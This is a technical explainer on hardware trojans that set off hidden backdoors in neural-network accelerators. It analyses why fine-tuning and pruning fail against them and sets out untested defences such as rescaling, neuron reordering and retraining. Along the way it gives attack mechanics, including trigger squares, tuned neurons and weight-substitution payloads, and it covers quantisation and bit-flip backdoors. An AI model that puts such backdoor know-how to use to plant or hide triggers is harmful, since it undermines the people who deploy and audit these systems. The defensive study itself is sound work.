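| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 97.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

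The paper's text reports 100% attack success "across all settings", but its table shows this only for the one-neuron attacks and for MNIST. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* repeats the text's broader claim and reports that the attack survives fine-tuning and pruning "at full strength".

The correction makes little practical difference. The largest fall in the table is seven percentage points, for fine-tuning on ImageNet with ResNet-18, and the square still worked nine times out of ten. Neural Attention Distillation lowered the three-neuron attack's success rate by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Democratic Training lowered it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on GTSRB and 6.9 on ImageNet (from 97.0% to 90.1%).

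Adding real triggered images to the fine-tuning data did not help the defender. Averaged over the six rows other than MNIST, plain fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate by about 3.6 points, and fine-tuning with triggered images lowered it by about 2.6. The attack succeeded more often after fine-tuning with triggered images than after plain fine-tuning in four of the six rows, and equally often in one. With an ordinary backdoor, one would expect these images to be the defender's most valuable resource.

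### Why training leaves the tuned neurons alone

Amgain and colleagues explain this by noting that the altered network, run as software, already classifies triggered images correctly, so training treats them as a harmless variation of the ordinary images. They add that this reinforces the neurons' response to the square. The higher success rates after training with triggered images are compatible with that, but most of the differences are small, and the team does not report how strongly the neurons responded before and after. It is safer to say that training puts little pressure on the neurons to weaken their response.

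The gradient, which determines how the training program changes each weight, makes the reason clearer. The following argument is reconstructed from standard training mathematics; Amgain and colleagues do not give it.

Suppose the owner trains with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers. For one image it is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Take a neuron with inputs h, weights w, total z = w·h + b and activation a = σ(z). The gradient for its weights is

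∂L/∂w = [Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ∂sₖ/∂a] · σ′(z) · h,

where sₖ is the logit of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The term pₖ − yₖ measures how wrong the answer is. The term ∂sₖ/∂a measures how much the neuron influences the logits, and σ′(z) is the slope of the neuron's fixed function. Because the formula multiplies them, the weights barely move if any one of the three is close to zero.

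The error is small when the network already classifies an image correctly. With an ordinary backdoor, a triggered image might get a probability of 0.01 for its correct class, giving an error of 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 for that class. In a network meant for the hardware trojan, the same image might get 0.99, giving an error of −0.01. The gradient on the weights is then about a hundred times smaller, other things being equal. Real triggered images are therefore nearly worthless for fine-tuning here, although they are useful against an ordinary backdoor.

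In the three-neuron attack, the neuron's influence is small by design. Before choosing a neuron, Amgain and colleagues set its activation to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on 100 clean images. They accepted the neuron only if the drop was below 0.05%. One extra mistake among 100 images lowers accuracy by a full percentage point, so a neuron qualified only if switching it off caused no drop at all. Later layers evidently make little use of such a neuron. This suggests that its gradient is small, but not necessarily zero, because switching a neuron off can shift the probabilities without changing any answer.

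Amgain and colleagues picked the neuron for the one-neuron attack at random, so this part of the argument does not apply to that attack. But in the simplest version of the attack, the neuron's total is negative for every clean image. ReLU is flat for negative totals, so σ′(z) = 0 and the gradient from clean images is exactly zero, however long the owner trains.

One force could still move such a neuron. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, both common values, each step multiplies a weight by 0.999995. If the bias shrinks by the same factor, the total w·h + b keeps its sign, and a trojan that reads only the sign bit notices no change. A trojan that fires at 8 when the square produces 30 would fall silent only after about 264,000 steps. That is nearly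 680 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128, and fine-tuning normally takes a few passes or a few dozen. (The calculation leaves out batch normalisation, a rescaling step in the larger networks that can also shift a neuron's response.)

The same reasoning suggests why only the three-neuron attack weakened. A first-layer neuron takes pixels as input, and training cannot change those. Neurons in later layers take the outputs of earlier layers, which fine-tuning alters for reasons unrelated to the trojan, so some drift in their response to the square is unavoidable. The circuit also needs all three neurons to exceed their thresholds at once. If the three fail independently, a drop from 97% to 90% requires each to miss only about one more triggered image in forty. The small falls in the table are therefore probably side effects of general drift, and there is no sign that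 any defence identified the neurons.

### The lack of methods made for hardware trojans

The six defences all address problems in the network alone. A limited search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no method from 2025 or 2026 that retrains a network specifically to stop a hardware trojan's trigger from working. Such a method may exist, but the wider literature gives some reason to think the gap is real. *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators* notes that most research on these accelerators explores new ways of inserting trojans and that countermeasures receive less attention. The countermeasures it discusses detect trojans while the chip runs and tend to be costly.

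The closest related work is *SafeLight* (2024), which deals with accelerators that calculate with light instead of electric current. In these chips, tiny rings called microring resonators carry out the multiplications. Trojans that tampered with 10% of the rings reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by 7.49% to 80.46%, depending on the network. *SafeLight* proposes techniques to make the accelerator more robust and reports that the best of them effectively recover the lost accuracy. These techniques counter the damage an active trojan does to the calculation but do not change the trigger.

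Researchers who design attacks mostly suggest defences other than fine-tuning and pruning. *FINN-Tro* proposes to evaluate verification checkers, which would examine the generated circuit. Amgain and colleagues suggest that design software could compare the compiled network's path through the chip with the hardware layout. Both ideas depend on the companies that make the chip or the design tools.

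### Training objectives that might work

An owner who wants to try anyway needs a training objective that acts on the neurons' responses, because the network's outputs contain no errors to correct. The ideas below follow from how the attack works, but nobody appears to have tested them against a hardware trojan, and they could be wrong.

Looking for the trigger first is unlikely to help. *Backdoor Mitigation in Deep Neural Networks via Strategic Retraining* (2022) divides a defence into a detection phase and a mitigation phase that uses the detection results. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in their programme. It works backwards from a network's behaviour to the pattern that sets off its backdoor. For image classifiers, this usually means searching for a small patch that changes the network's classification. The three-by-three square doesn't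 change the classification until the network runs on the compromised chip, so the detection phase finds nothing for the mitigation phase to use.

#### Penalising unusual activations

The owner could instead train the network to avoid extreme activations. The owner would first have to find inputs that drive each neuron to an extreme. Penalising extreme activations on clean images alone would achieve nothing, because the tuned neurons behave normally on them.

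In the first layer this needs no search. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest total that any image can produce in a neuron with weights wᵢ and bias b is

M = b + Σᵢ max(wᵢ, 0).

The neuron reaches it when every pixel with a positive weight is at 1 and every other pixel is at 0. Amgain and colleagues use the same principle to choose the pixel values of their optimised square. The owner could calculate M for each neuron and compare it with Q, the neuron's largest activation on clean images. The training objective would become

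L + λ Σ max(0, M − cQ)²,

with the sum running over the neurons. Here c sets how far M may exceed Q, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary errors. The penalty produces a gradient whether or not the network classifies triggered images correctly, which is exactly what the tested defences lacked. For a neuron that never responds to clean images, Q is zero, and the penalty keeps pushing until no image can activate the neuron.

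This defence would also harm benign neurons. A neuron that detects edges responds most strongly to a perfect edge at full contrast, which few photographs contain, so its M also lies well above its Q. The owner would have to choose a value of c that spares such neurons but still catches the tuned ones, without knowing the size of the attacker's margin. Deeper layers also have no simple formula for M, so the owner would have to search for an extreme input for each of several thousand channels and repeat the search as training changes them.

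#### Removing or resetting expendable neurons

The three-neuron attack uses only neurons that the network can do without, so the owner can also switch off one neuron at a time and list those whose loss doesn't change clean accuracy. The list should contain the attacker's three, because later layers made little use of them before the alteration and probably still don't. It should also contain the neuron used in the simplest one-neuron attack, because that neuron already outputs zero on clean images. The list might miss the neuron in the version that Amgain and colleagues adjusted for the pruning test, since that neuron is active on clean images and they chose it at random.

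Fine-pruning removes the least active neurons first, so it keeps neurons that are highly active but useless. Ranking neurons by their effect on accuracy would put these near the top of the list of candidates for pruning, but that list could be very long. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers, and many of them may be expendable individually even though removing them all would damage the network.

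Resetting the listed neurons is gentler than removing them because they can become useful again. The owner gives them new random weights and trains the network on clean images. The reset erases the attacker's tuning in one step, without depending on the gradient to undo it. If the owner resets a random half of the list, the chance of including at least one of the attacker's three neurons is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, and resetting one is enough to stop the circuit. Resetting the other half in a second round would cover the whole list without disabling more than half of it at any time.

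The owner doesn't need a list to counter the one-neuron attack, because Amgain and colleagues always place that neuron in the first layer. In VGG-16, this layer has 64 channels with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights in a network of many millions. The owner could reset the entire layer and retrain. The later layers would have to adapt to new inputs, and how much accuracy the network would lose is an open question.

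A reset may also expose a trojan. Suppose the circuit still monitors the tuned neuron's former location on the chip and fires whenever the sign bit indicates a positive total. An ordinary neuron in that location has a positive total for many ordinary images. The chip would then assign a large share of them to the attacker's class, and a simple accuracy test on the finished chip would reveal the problem before deployment. Removing the neuron by setting its weights and bias to zero could have an even stronger effect. In the 32-bit format, an ordinary zero has the same sign bit as a positive number, so a circuit that checks only this bit would fire on every image.

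#### Training a new network

Retraining a downloaded network from new random weights removes every alteration, since none of the old weights remain. But it requires the full set of labelled training images and enough computing power, and an owner with both would probably have trained a network in-house instead of downloading one.

Distillation could reduce the resources needed. The owner trains a new network to reproduce the downloaded network's outputs on clean images, which requires images but no labels. An ordinary backdoor might pass to the new network through the old network's wrong outputs. The network meant for the hardware trojan produces no wrong outputs for triggered images when it runs as software, so nothing in the training particularly favours a neuron that responds only to the square. Neural Attention Distillation, which barely affected the attack, differs in that it works on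 the altered network itself and so keeps the tuned neurons in place.

None of these measures helps if the hardware maker tunes the neurons after the handover, or if the trigger reads pixels or counts inferences. Another defence that Liu and colleagues tested in 2017 may be more useful against pixel triggers. They placed an autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce clean images, in front of the classifier. It distorted unfamiliar images so much that 90.2% of the printed fours no longer set off the trojan, and it required no access to the classifier's weights. If the autoencoder ran on a separate, trusted chip, it would also alter the pixels before a hardware trojan could read them. It is unknown whether it would distort a small square or a large fractal enough to stop either from working as a trigger, and the device would have to run a second network for every image.

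## Recalibration that leaves the network's answers unchanged

Fine-tuning barely changes the tuned neurons, because the network's answers contain no errors for it to correct. An owner can instead adjust the weights so that the values inside the network change but every answer stays the same. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that infinitely many networks compute any given network function. A user could not tell these networks apart, but a trojan that reads activations may receive a different signal from each.

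Nobody appears to have tested this idea against a hardware trojan. Amgain and colleagues tested six defences that change the network itself, but none of them rescales neurons, reorders them, clips their activations or changes the quantisation. They mention quantisation defences only as related work. Everything below about the effect on trojans is therefore derived rather than tested, and the experiments come from research on backdoors in the weights.

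### Rescaling a neuron

Take a hidden neuron with inputs h, weights w and bias b, so that its activation is a = ReLU(w·h + b). Each neuron k in the next layer multiplies this activation by a weight vₖ. Now choose a number c > 0, multiply w and b by c, and divide every vₖ by c. Multiplying a total by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). The new activation is

a′ = ReLU(cw·h + cb) = c·ReLU(w·h + b) = ca,

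and neuron k receives

(vₖ/c)·ca = vₖ·a,

exactly as before. All later layers therefore compute the same values, including the logits. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives this proof for fully connected networks. In a convolutional layer, all positions in a channel use the same weights, so the owner chooses one c per channel.

Suppose a trojan fires when the exponent field of an activation exceeds 128, which happens when the activation is 4 or more. The square in the image produces an activation of 6.0.

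| Image | Original activation | c | New activation | Stored exponent | Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | 6.0 = 1.5 × 2² | 1 (no change) | 6.0 | 129 | fires |
| With the square | 6.0 | 1/4 | 1.5 = 1.5 × 2⁰ | 127 | silent |
| Ordinary | 1.2 = 1.2 × 2⁰ | 1 (no change) | 1.2 | 127 | silent |
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 4 | 4.8 = 1.2 × 2² | 129 | fires |

Shrinking the activation stops the trojan. Enlarging it makes the trojan fire on ordinary images, so an accuracy test on the finished chip could expose it. Enlarging is less reliable against the three-neuron attack, because an ordinary image would have to push all three neurons over their thresholds at once. Rescaling also has no effect on a neuron that outputs zero.

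If c is a power of two, the answers stay the same even in the chip's rounded arithmetic. Multiplying by 1/4, for example, lowers the exponent field by 2 and leaves the other digits unchanged, so each rounding step gives the same digits as before unless a number becomes too small for the format.

The owner doesn't need to find the tuned neurons, because all the hidden neurons can be rescaled together. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule. If neuron u has the factor λᵤ and neuron v the factor λᵥ, the weight from u to v is multiplied by λᵥ/λᵤ and the bias of v by λᵥ. Inputs and outputs keep a factor of 1. When every hidden neuron has the same factor c, the weights between hidden layers don't change. The owner multiplies the first layer's weights and all the hidden biases by c, and divides the last layer's weights by c. With c = 2⁻²⁰, every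 hidden activation shrinks to about a millionth of its size. The trojan in the example would then fire only if the activation before rescaling was about 4.2 million.

This is much stronger than anything fine-tuning achieved, but it works only if the attacker sets the threshold before seeing the rescaled weights. A chip maker who receives those weights first can lower the threshold by 20.

The owner could get around this by giving the contractor one version of the network and later loading another. For example, the trojan of Odetola and colleagues fires when the first fully connected layer outputs a value between 1,833 and 1,943. If the owner loads a version whose outputs in that layer are a quarter as large, the trojan fires only when the original output would have been between 7,332 and 7,772, which the network would hardly ever produce. If the outputs are four times as large, any original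 output between about 458 and 486 sets it off, and the owner should soon notice.

Running public images through the network defeats the disguised checking images that Odetola and colleagues proposed. A contractor who did this with the rescaled version would get only the wrong range of values. The contractor's checks would all pass, because both versions give identical answers. The owner needs an accelerator that accepts new weights after manufacture, and a way to load them without software from the attacker. A customer who wants the weights wired into the chip, as Clements and Lao assume, can't use this defence.

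### Limits of rescaling

Rescaling by a positive c has no effect on a trigger that reads only the sign bit, because w·h + b and c(w·h + b) have the same sign. A negative c would reverse the sign, but it would also change the network's answers, because ReLU(−z) does not generally equal −ReLU(z). For z = 3, the first is 0 and the second is −3.

For the simplest one-neuron attack, the owner could lower the neuron's bias instead. The neuron's total is negative on every clean image, so it already outputs zero, and lowering the bias doesn't change the network's answers to those images. If M is the largest total that any image can produce, subtracting slightly more than M from the bias keeps the total negative even when the square is present. Unlike setting the neuron's weights and bias to zero, this doesn't make a sign-bit circuit fire on every image. The owner could apply the change to every first-layer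 neuron that outputs zero on all available clean images. A few of these neurons may respond to rare but genuine images, and the change would remove those responses.

Skip connections restrict the choice of c. A skip connection carries a layer's input past one or more layers and adds it to their output; ResNet-18 has several. Most of them have no adjustable weight, which amounts to a fixed weight of 1. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) states that every weight must change by the ratio of the factors of the two neurons it connects. A weight fixed at 1 therefore requires λᵥ = λᵤ, so all channels along a chain of skip connections need the same factor. A single factor for the whole network meets this condition. An owner who wants different factors can still choose them freely for the channels inside each block that the skip connection bypasses.

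*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves its version of the rescaling rule only for networks without normalisation layers. In a finished network, however, batch normalisation is a fixed multiplication and addition, so the owner can merge it into the preceding layer's weights and bias and then rescale as usual. Some networks for small devices use a version of ReLU that caps activations at 6. For these networks, the owner would also have to multiply the cap by c, which a chip with a fixed cap may not allow.

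### Why integer chips can cancel the rescaling

The exponent example assumes 32-bit floating-point numbers, but many accelerators store integers. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, write quantisation as

Q(W) = s · clip(round(W/s), n, p).

Here W is a weight, s is the scale (the size of one step), and clip limits the integer to the range from n to p. In symmetric quantisation to B bits, as *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) defines it, the scale is

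s = max|W| / (2^(B−1) − 1),

so with 8 bits it is the largest weight divided by 127. Per-channel quantisation calculates a separate s for each channel.

If the owner multiplies all the weights of a channel by c, the largest weight grows by the same factor and the scale becomes cs. The stored integers are then

round(cW/(cs)) = round(W/s),

the same as before. For example, a channel with the weights 0.5, −1.27 and 0.3 has a scale of 0.01 and the integers 50, −127 and 30. With c = 1/4 the weights become 0.125, −0.3175 and 0.075, the scale becomes 0.0025, and the integers are still 50, −127 and 30. If the inputs are also the same, the chip adds up the same integer products. A trojan that reads this sum notices no difference, because c affects only the scale that the chip applies afterwards.

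Rescaling may still have an effect if the trojan reads the finished activation. Chips usually store activations as integers too, often with one scale for a whole layer. Suppose the largest activation in a layer is 12.7, so the scale is 0.1 and the chip stores an activation of 6.0 as 60. Rescaling only that neuron by 1/4 gives 1.5, which the chip stores as 15. Rescaling the whole layer by 1/4 also lowers the largest activation to 3.175 and the scale to 0.025, so the chip still stores 60. Using one factor for all neurons, the simplest method for floating-point chips, therefore leaves the stored integers unchanged on a chip with one scale per layer.

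Different factors for different neurons would work better, but they can reduce accuracy. Shrinking one neuron's activation to a quarter makes its outgoing weights four times as large. If one of them becomes the largest weight in a channel of the next layer, the step size for that channel grows, and the chip stores the channel's other weights less precisely. Some quantisation software also rescales neurons to even out the ranges of their incoming and outgoing weights. It would produce the same ranges whether or not the owner had rescaled the neurons first, so it would undo the owner's change.

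### Rescaling as preparation for pruning or fine-tuning

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their average activation, which an attacker can change without changing the network's answers. The attacker can make a useless neuron look active by multiplying its activation by a large number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which is about ordinary pruning, proposes measuring a neuron by the variance of its activation multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Rescaling multiplies the variance by c² and divides the sum by c², so the product doesn't change.

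This measure might help against the three-neuron attack, which tunes neurons that the later layers don't need. If they are unneeded because their outgoing weights are small, they would rank low, and the owner would find them without switching off every neuron in turn. If they are unneeded for another reason, such as other neurons duplicating them, the measure could miss them.

Rescaling also affects how fast fine-tuning changes a neuron. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* shows that it alters how fast the incoming and outgoing weights change relative to each other. With c = 1/4, the outgoing weights are four times as large, which makes the gradient on the incoming weights four times as large. The incoming weights are also a quarter of their former size, so at the same learning rate, plain gradient descent changes them 16 times as fast relative to their size.

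An owner could shrink one layer, fine-tune, and repeat for the other layers. This should make the tuned neurons drift further than in ordinary fine-tuning, but useful neurons would drift faster too. The simplest one-neuron attack would survive because its gradient on clean images is exactly zero, and scaling the gradient leaves it at zero.

### Reordering neurons

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. On a dedicated accelerator, if the owner moves a tuned neuron after the attacker has fixed the circuit, the trojan monitors the wrong neuron.

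Suppose the three-neuron attack uses layers with 64, 128 and 256 channels, and each channel has its own circuitry. If the owner shuffles every layer at random, the chance that all three tuned neurons stay in place is 1/(64 × 128 × 256), or about one in two million. An exponent trigger would then probably not fire, because ordinary neurons would seldom exceed all three thresholds together. A sign-bit circuit would probably fire on many ordinary images, which would reveal the trojan.

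Unlike rescaling, reordering works on integer chips and against sign-bit triggers. Skip connections limit it much as they limit rescaling, because the owner has to use the same channel order along a whole chain. Some chips compute several channels one after another on the same circuitry. These chips have fewer separate places to move a neuron, so a random shuffle is more likely to leave it where the trojan can read it.

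Reordering neurons helps less on a general-purpose accelerator whose compiler the attacker controls. Amgain and colleagues state that the compiler can restore the match automatically once the attacker supplies the neurons' new locations. An attacker with both versions of the network could find those locations without much difficulty, because rescaling preserves the proportions between a neuron's weights.

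### Clipping activations and updating normalisation

Clipping sets limits on each neuron's activation. *BadActs* (2024) uses it against ordinary backdoors in transformer classifiers, which are common in language processing. The method uses clean data to fit a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, making the interval as narrow as possible without reducing accuracy. When the network is in use, any activation outside the interval is moved to the nearest limit.

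Whether an upper limit on activations stops a hardware trojan depends on where the trojan's circuit reads the value. Suppose a neuron never exceeds 3 on clean images, the trigger square raises it to 30, and the trojan fires at 8. With the limit set to 3, a circuit that reads the clipped activation gets 3 and doesn't fire. A circuit that reads the total before clipping, as sign-bit triggers must, still gets 30. The owner can build the limit into the weights with one extra neuron, using min(a, u) = a − ReLU(a − u), where a is the activation and u is the limit, but the original neuron still reaches 30, so a trojan that reads it still fires.

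Clipping can fail even when the circuit reads the clipped value. Amgain and colleagues found that a single neuron in a deeper layer doesn't always separate clean and triggered images perfectly, so some clean activations exceed the attacker's threshold. A limit set at the largest clean activation would then be too high to stop the trojan. A lower limit might work, but it would change some clean activations and possibly the network's answers.

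Integer quantisation already clips activations, but it usually uses one range for a whole layer. In a layer with a range up to 12.7, a neuron that normally stays below 3 can still rise to 12.7 when the square appears.

Re-estimating normalisation statistics could have a more surprising effect. Batch normalisation turns a neuron's total z into

y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z that the network recorded during training, and γ and β are learned constants. If an attacker edits the weights after training and leaves the stored values of μ and σ as they were, they no longer fit the tuned neuron. The owner can calculate them again from clean images.

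In a made-up example, μ = 0, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0. After the attacker's edit, clean images give totals around −5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the square raises the total to 3. Replacing the old statistics with the new ones moves y from around −2.5 to around 0 for clean images, and from 1.5 to 8 for the square. The stronger response to the square makes a trigger that reads exponents more likely to fire. But about half the clean images now produce a positive value, and a sign-bit trojan that reads y would fire on all of them, which would expose it. This measure requires batch normalisation, which the LeNet that Amgain and colleagues used doesn't have.

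*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses the normalisation step differently, to reverse the shift in activations that a backdoor trigger causes. It relies on a successful trigger shifting the activations of different images in a similar direction. The owner needs triggered images or a reconstruction of the trigger to measure that shift.

### Changing how the weights are rounded

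Quantisation offers one more choice, because each weight can round up or down. Research on this choice deals with a different attack, the quantisation-conditioned backdoor, in which the attacker trains a network to classify triggered images correctly in full precision but wrongly after quantisation. As with a hardware trojan, the owner's tests on the original network find nothing. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) explains that ordinary defences struggle with such conditional backdoors because the networks behave much like benign ones until a particular operation activates the backdoor. Unlike a hardware trojan, this backdoor is in the quantised weights, so it produces wrong answers on any chip and in software.

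Li and colleagues traced the known attacks to rounding errors. Rounding normally moves each weight to the nearest allowed value, and the attacker trains the weights so that these shifts together activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, reversing the rounding for the 10% of weights with the largest errors lowered the attack success rate to almost zero. At 8 bits, clean accuracy fell much less than the attack success rate, but at 4 bits the results fluctuated and accuracy could fall severely.

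The EFRAP defence therefore learns which weights to round the other way. It favours weights with large rounding errors, where the change also adds the least error. A weight of 2.4 steps normally rounds to 2, and rounding it to 3 increases the error only from 0.4 to 0.6 steps. For a weight of 2.1 steps, the error would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. EFRAP also keeps each layer's outputs close to those of the full-precision network, and it needs only 1% of the clean data, without labels.

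Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, describe a second defence, LAC, in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*. LAC corrects the quantised network's activations layer by layer. It also uses the full-precision network's normalisation statistics to estimate what triggered activations look like.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, compared both defences with their own, QVec. QVec moves each weight away from its rounded value before quantisation:

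W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W).

With α = 0.5, a weight of 2.4 steps moves to 2.6 and rounds to 3 instead of 2. So if the scale stays the same, QVec also reverses the rounding of weights with large errors. The figures below are success rates for the Qu-ANTI-zation attack. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, and MobileNetV2 is a network designed for small devices. The QVec setting shown may reduce the network's accuracy by as much as 5%.

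| Dataset | Network | Bits | No defence | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 8 | 96.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 4 | 97.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 8 | 99.7% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 4 | 99.0% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 8 | 97.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
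| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 4 | 90.2% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

All three defences work well here, but Yang and colleagues slightly overstate the result for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 when they claim that QVec consistently suppresses the backdoor. Against another attack on MobileNetV2, with Tiny-ImageNet at 4 bits, the 2024 defences EFRAP and LAC left success rates of 38.6% and 36.7%, compared with 12.9% for QVec. However, QVec chooses α partly by measuring the attack's success, which an owner can't do without knowing the trigger.

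Seo, Park and Park (2026) make this objection in *ReQOR*, which studies the problem in large language models. Their method compares each part of the quantised model with its full-precision counterpart on harmless text and adds a small correction where the two differ most. It needs no information about the attack, but the device must compute the correction alongside the quantised model.

None of these methods has an obvious target in a network meant for a hardware trojan. A tuned neuron responds to the square before and after quantisation, so its response doesn't depend on rounding errors. Changing the rounding also moves each weight by only one step. If a first-layer neuron has 27 positive weights that average half the size of the largest, and the square consists of white pixels with the value 1, the neuron's response without the bias is 13.5 times its largest weight. At 8 bits, one step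 is 1/127 of the largest weight, so rounding every weight down instead of up would lower the response by at most 1.6%. At 4 bits, the limit is 29%. If the square produces a response of 30 and the trojan fires at 8, the response would have to drop by more than 73% to stop the trojan from firing.

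## Training the network to withstand the payload

Changing the network's weights cannot stop a trojan from firing if its trigger depends only on the input pixels or the number of images processed. The owner can still try to train the network so that the payload is too weak to change its answer.

How well this can work depends on how much of the network lies behind the payload. Let H be the activations of one layer for a given image, and let F be everything that the later layers compute from them. A payload that changes the activations by p turns the output F(H) into F(H + p). The owner can't choose p but can train F to react weakly to it. Published payloads act at very different points:

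- **The image.** The trojan of Odetola and colleagues replaces the next image with a stored one. The whole network comes after this payload, but training is no help, because a good network will classify the wrong picture correctly.
- **Hidden activations.** Clements and Lao change the outputs of a few neurons in one layer.
- **Weights.** Warnecke and colleagues replace 30 of them.
- **A layer's arithmetic.** Some trojans make a multiplier less precise or make a comparison return the wrong value.
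- **Logits.** Amgain and colleagues raise the score of one class, and *FINN-Tro* can raise, lower or swap scores. The only step left after this payload is picking the highest score.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a network misclassify it. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data with their correct labels. In its usual form it minimises the average over the training images of

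max L(x + δ, y; W), with δ no larger than ε,

where L is the network's error, δ the change to the image x, y the correct class and W the weights. At each step the training program searches for the most harmful δ it can find for the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on x + δ. The network usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

The payload of Clements and Lao is in effect an adversarial example inside the network. They calculate which activations in a layer most influence the output, then change them one after another until the output changes. In their 2018 paper, they suggest that adversarial training before production could force an attacker to alter many more neurons. An active trojan might then cause a disturbance large enough for hardware tests, such as power measurements, to detect. They described this as ongoing work. A search in October 2026 found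 no published test of the idea, and Amgain and colleagues did not include adversarial training among their defences.

One result in the 2018 paper gives some support to the first half of the idea. Clements and Lao compared networks that use ReLU, which has no upper limit, with networks that use tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. To make the CIFAR-10 network assign a random trigger image to a chosen class, they had to alter about 3 or 4 of the 1,024 neurons in its fifth layer with ReLU, but about 47 with tanh. For MNIST, the numbers were about 5 and 89 out of 5,880. The owner's choice of activation function can therefore multiply the number of neurons an attacker must alter by more than ten. However, the attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time in these cases, and the comparison assumes that the trojan stays within the limits of tanh. A circuit that overwrites the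 value after tanh is applied could exceed those limits if the chip's number format allows larger values.

Clements and Lao also point out the difficulty that adversarial training changes pixels, while the trojan changes hidden layers. A changed image can only produce activations that the earlier layers can compute, but a trojan can write any value. The owner could instead disturb hidden activations during training by picking a layer at random, setting its k most influential neurons to harmful values, and training the network to give the correct answer anyway. This might protect against payloads that change up to k neurons in a layer, though an attacker could change more. This defence also appears to be untested.

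The second half of the proposal, that a larger trojan is easier to detect, is more doubtful. A tester can see the larger disturbance only after finding the trigger and setting off the trojan. The dormant circuit would also be larger, but the extra logic doesn't always show up in power measurements. In the MNIST designs of *FINN-Tro*, the trojan increased the number of look-up tables (an FPGA's basic logic blocks) by up to 6.7%, yet all six compromised designs drew slightly less power than the clean one.

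### Training against corrupted weights

Researchers have done much more work on networks whose weights change in memory. Most of it concerns bit flips caused by Rowhammer, but it is also relevant to trojans that replace weights.

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested an early targeted attack, the Targeted Bit Trojan, on CIFAR-10 with an 8-bit ResNet-18. Flipping 84 of the network's 88 million weight bits made it assign 92% of images with a trigger patch to the chosen class, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.9% to 82.3%, which an owner would notice. With 413 flips, accuracy fell only to 89.1%. A hardware trojan can avoid this trade-off between fewer flips and higher accuracy by substituting the weights only while its trigger is present, so the network always processes ordinary images with its original weights.

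A few bit flips can do so much damage because a single flip can greatly change a weight. In an 8-bit number the top bit is worth 128 steps, so flipping it turns a weight of 5 into −123. He et al. (CVPR 2020) proposed training networks with binarised weights. Each weight then has only two possible values, so a flip can only switch it from one to the other. Piecewise clustering, a milder version, adds a penalty during training that pulls the weights into two groups.

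*RA-BNN* (2021) describes binarisation as the most effective defence tried against the original bit-flip attack, which only destroys accuracy. Binarisation was less effective against attacks with a chosen target class. *T-BFA* (2020) reports success rates above 97% for such an attack against both binarisation and weight clustering. Clustering increased the number of flips needed about twofold and binarisation about fivefold, but the attack still needed tens of flips at most. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) reports 100% success against clustering.

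Binarisation stopped the attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) because that attack can flip no more bits than the network has pages of memory, and a binarised network takes up very few pages. This limit doesn't apply to a hardware trojan, which is a circuit inside the chip.

#### Flatter networks

The best recent result for image classifiers that a search found comes from Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*. Suppose an attack changes the weights W by Δ. For small changes, the error becomes approximately

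L(W + Δ) ≈ L(W) + ∇L·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

H is the Hessian, the table of the error's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves as the weights change. After training, the gradient ∇L is close to zero, so the damage from a small change to the weights depends on the last term. Pranto and colleagues add a multiple of the Hessian's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) to the training objective. H is far too large to compute for a real network, so they estimate the trace from products vᵀHv, where v is a random list of +1s and −1s.

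The formula applies only to small changes, so it does not cover bit flips. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, one flip can turn 0.002 into 6.8 × 10³⁵. Pranto and colleagues therefore flipped bits one at a time and counted the weights for which a single flip reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10%. In a small MNIST network, 48.3% of the weights were this vulnerable after ordinary training, compared with 47.0% after an existing method that guarantees resistance to small changes and 38.8% after the new training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the share fell from 40.1% to 33.6%.

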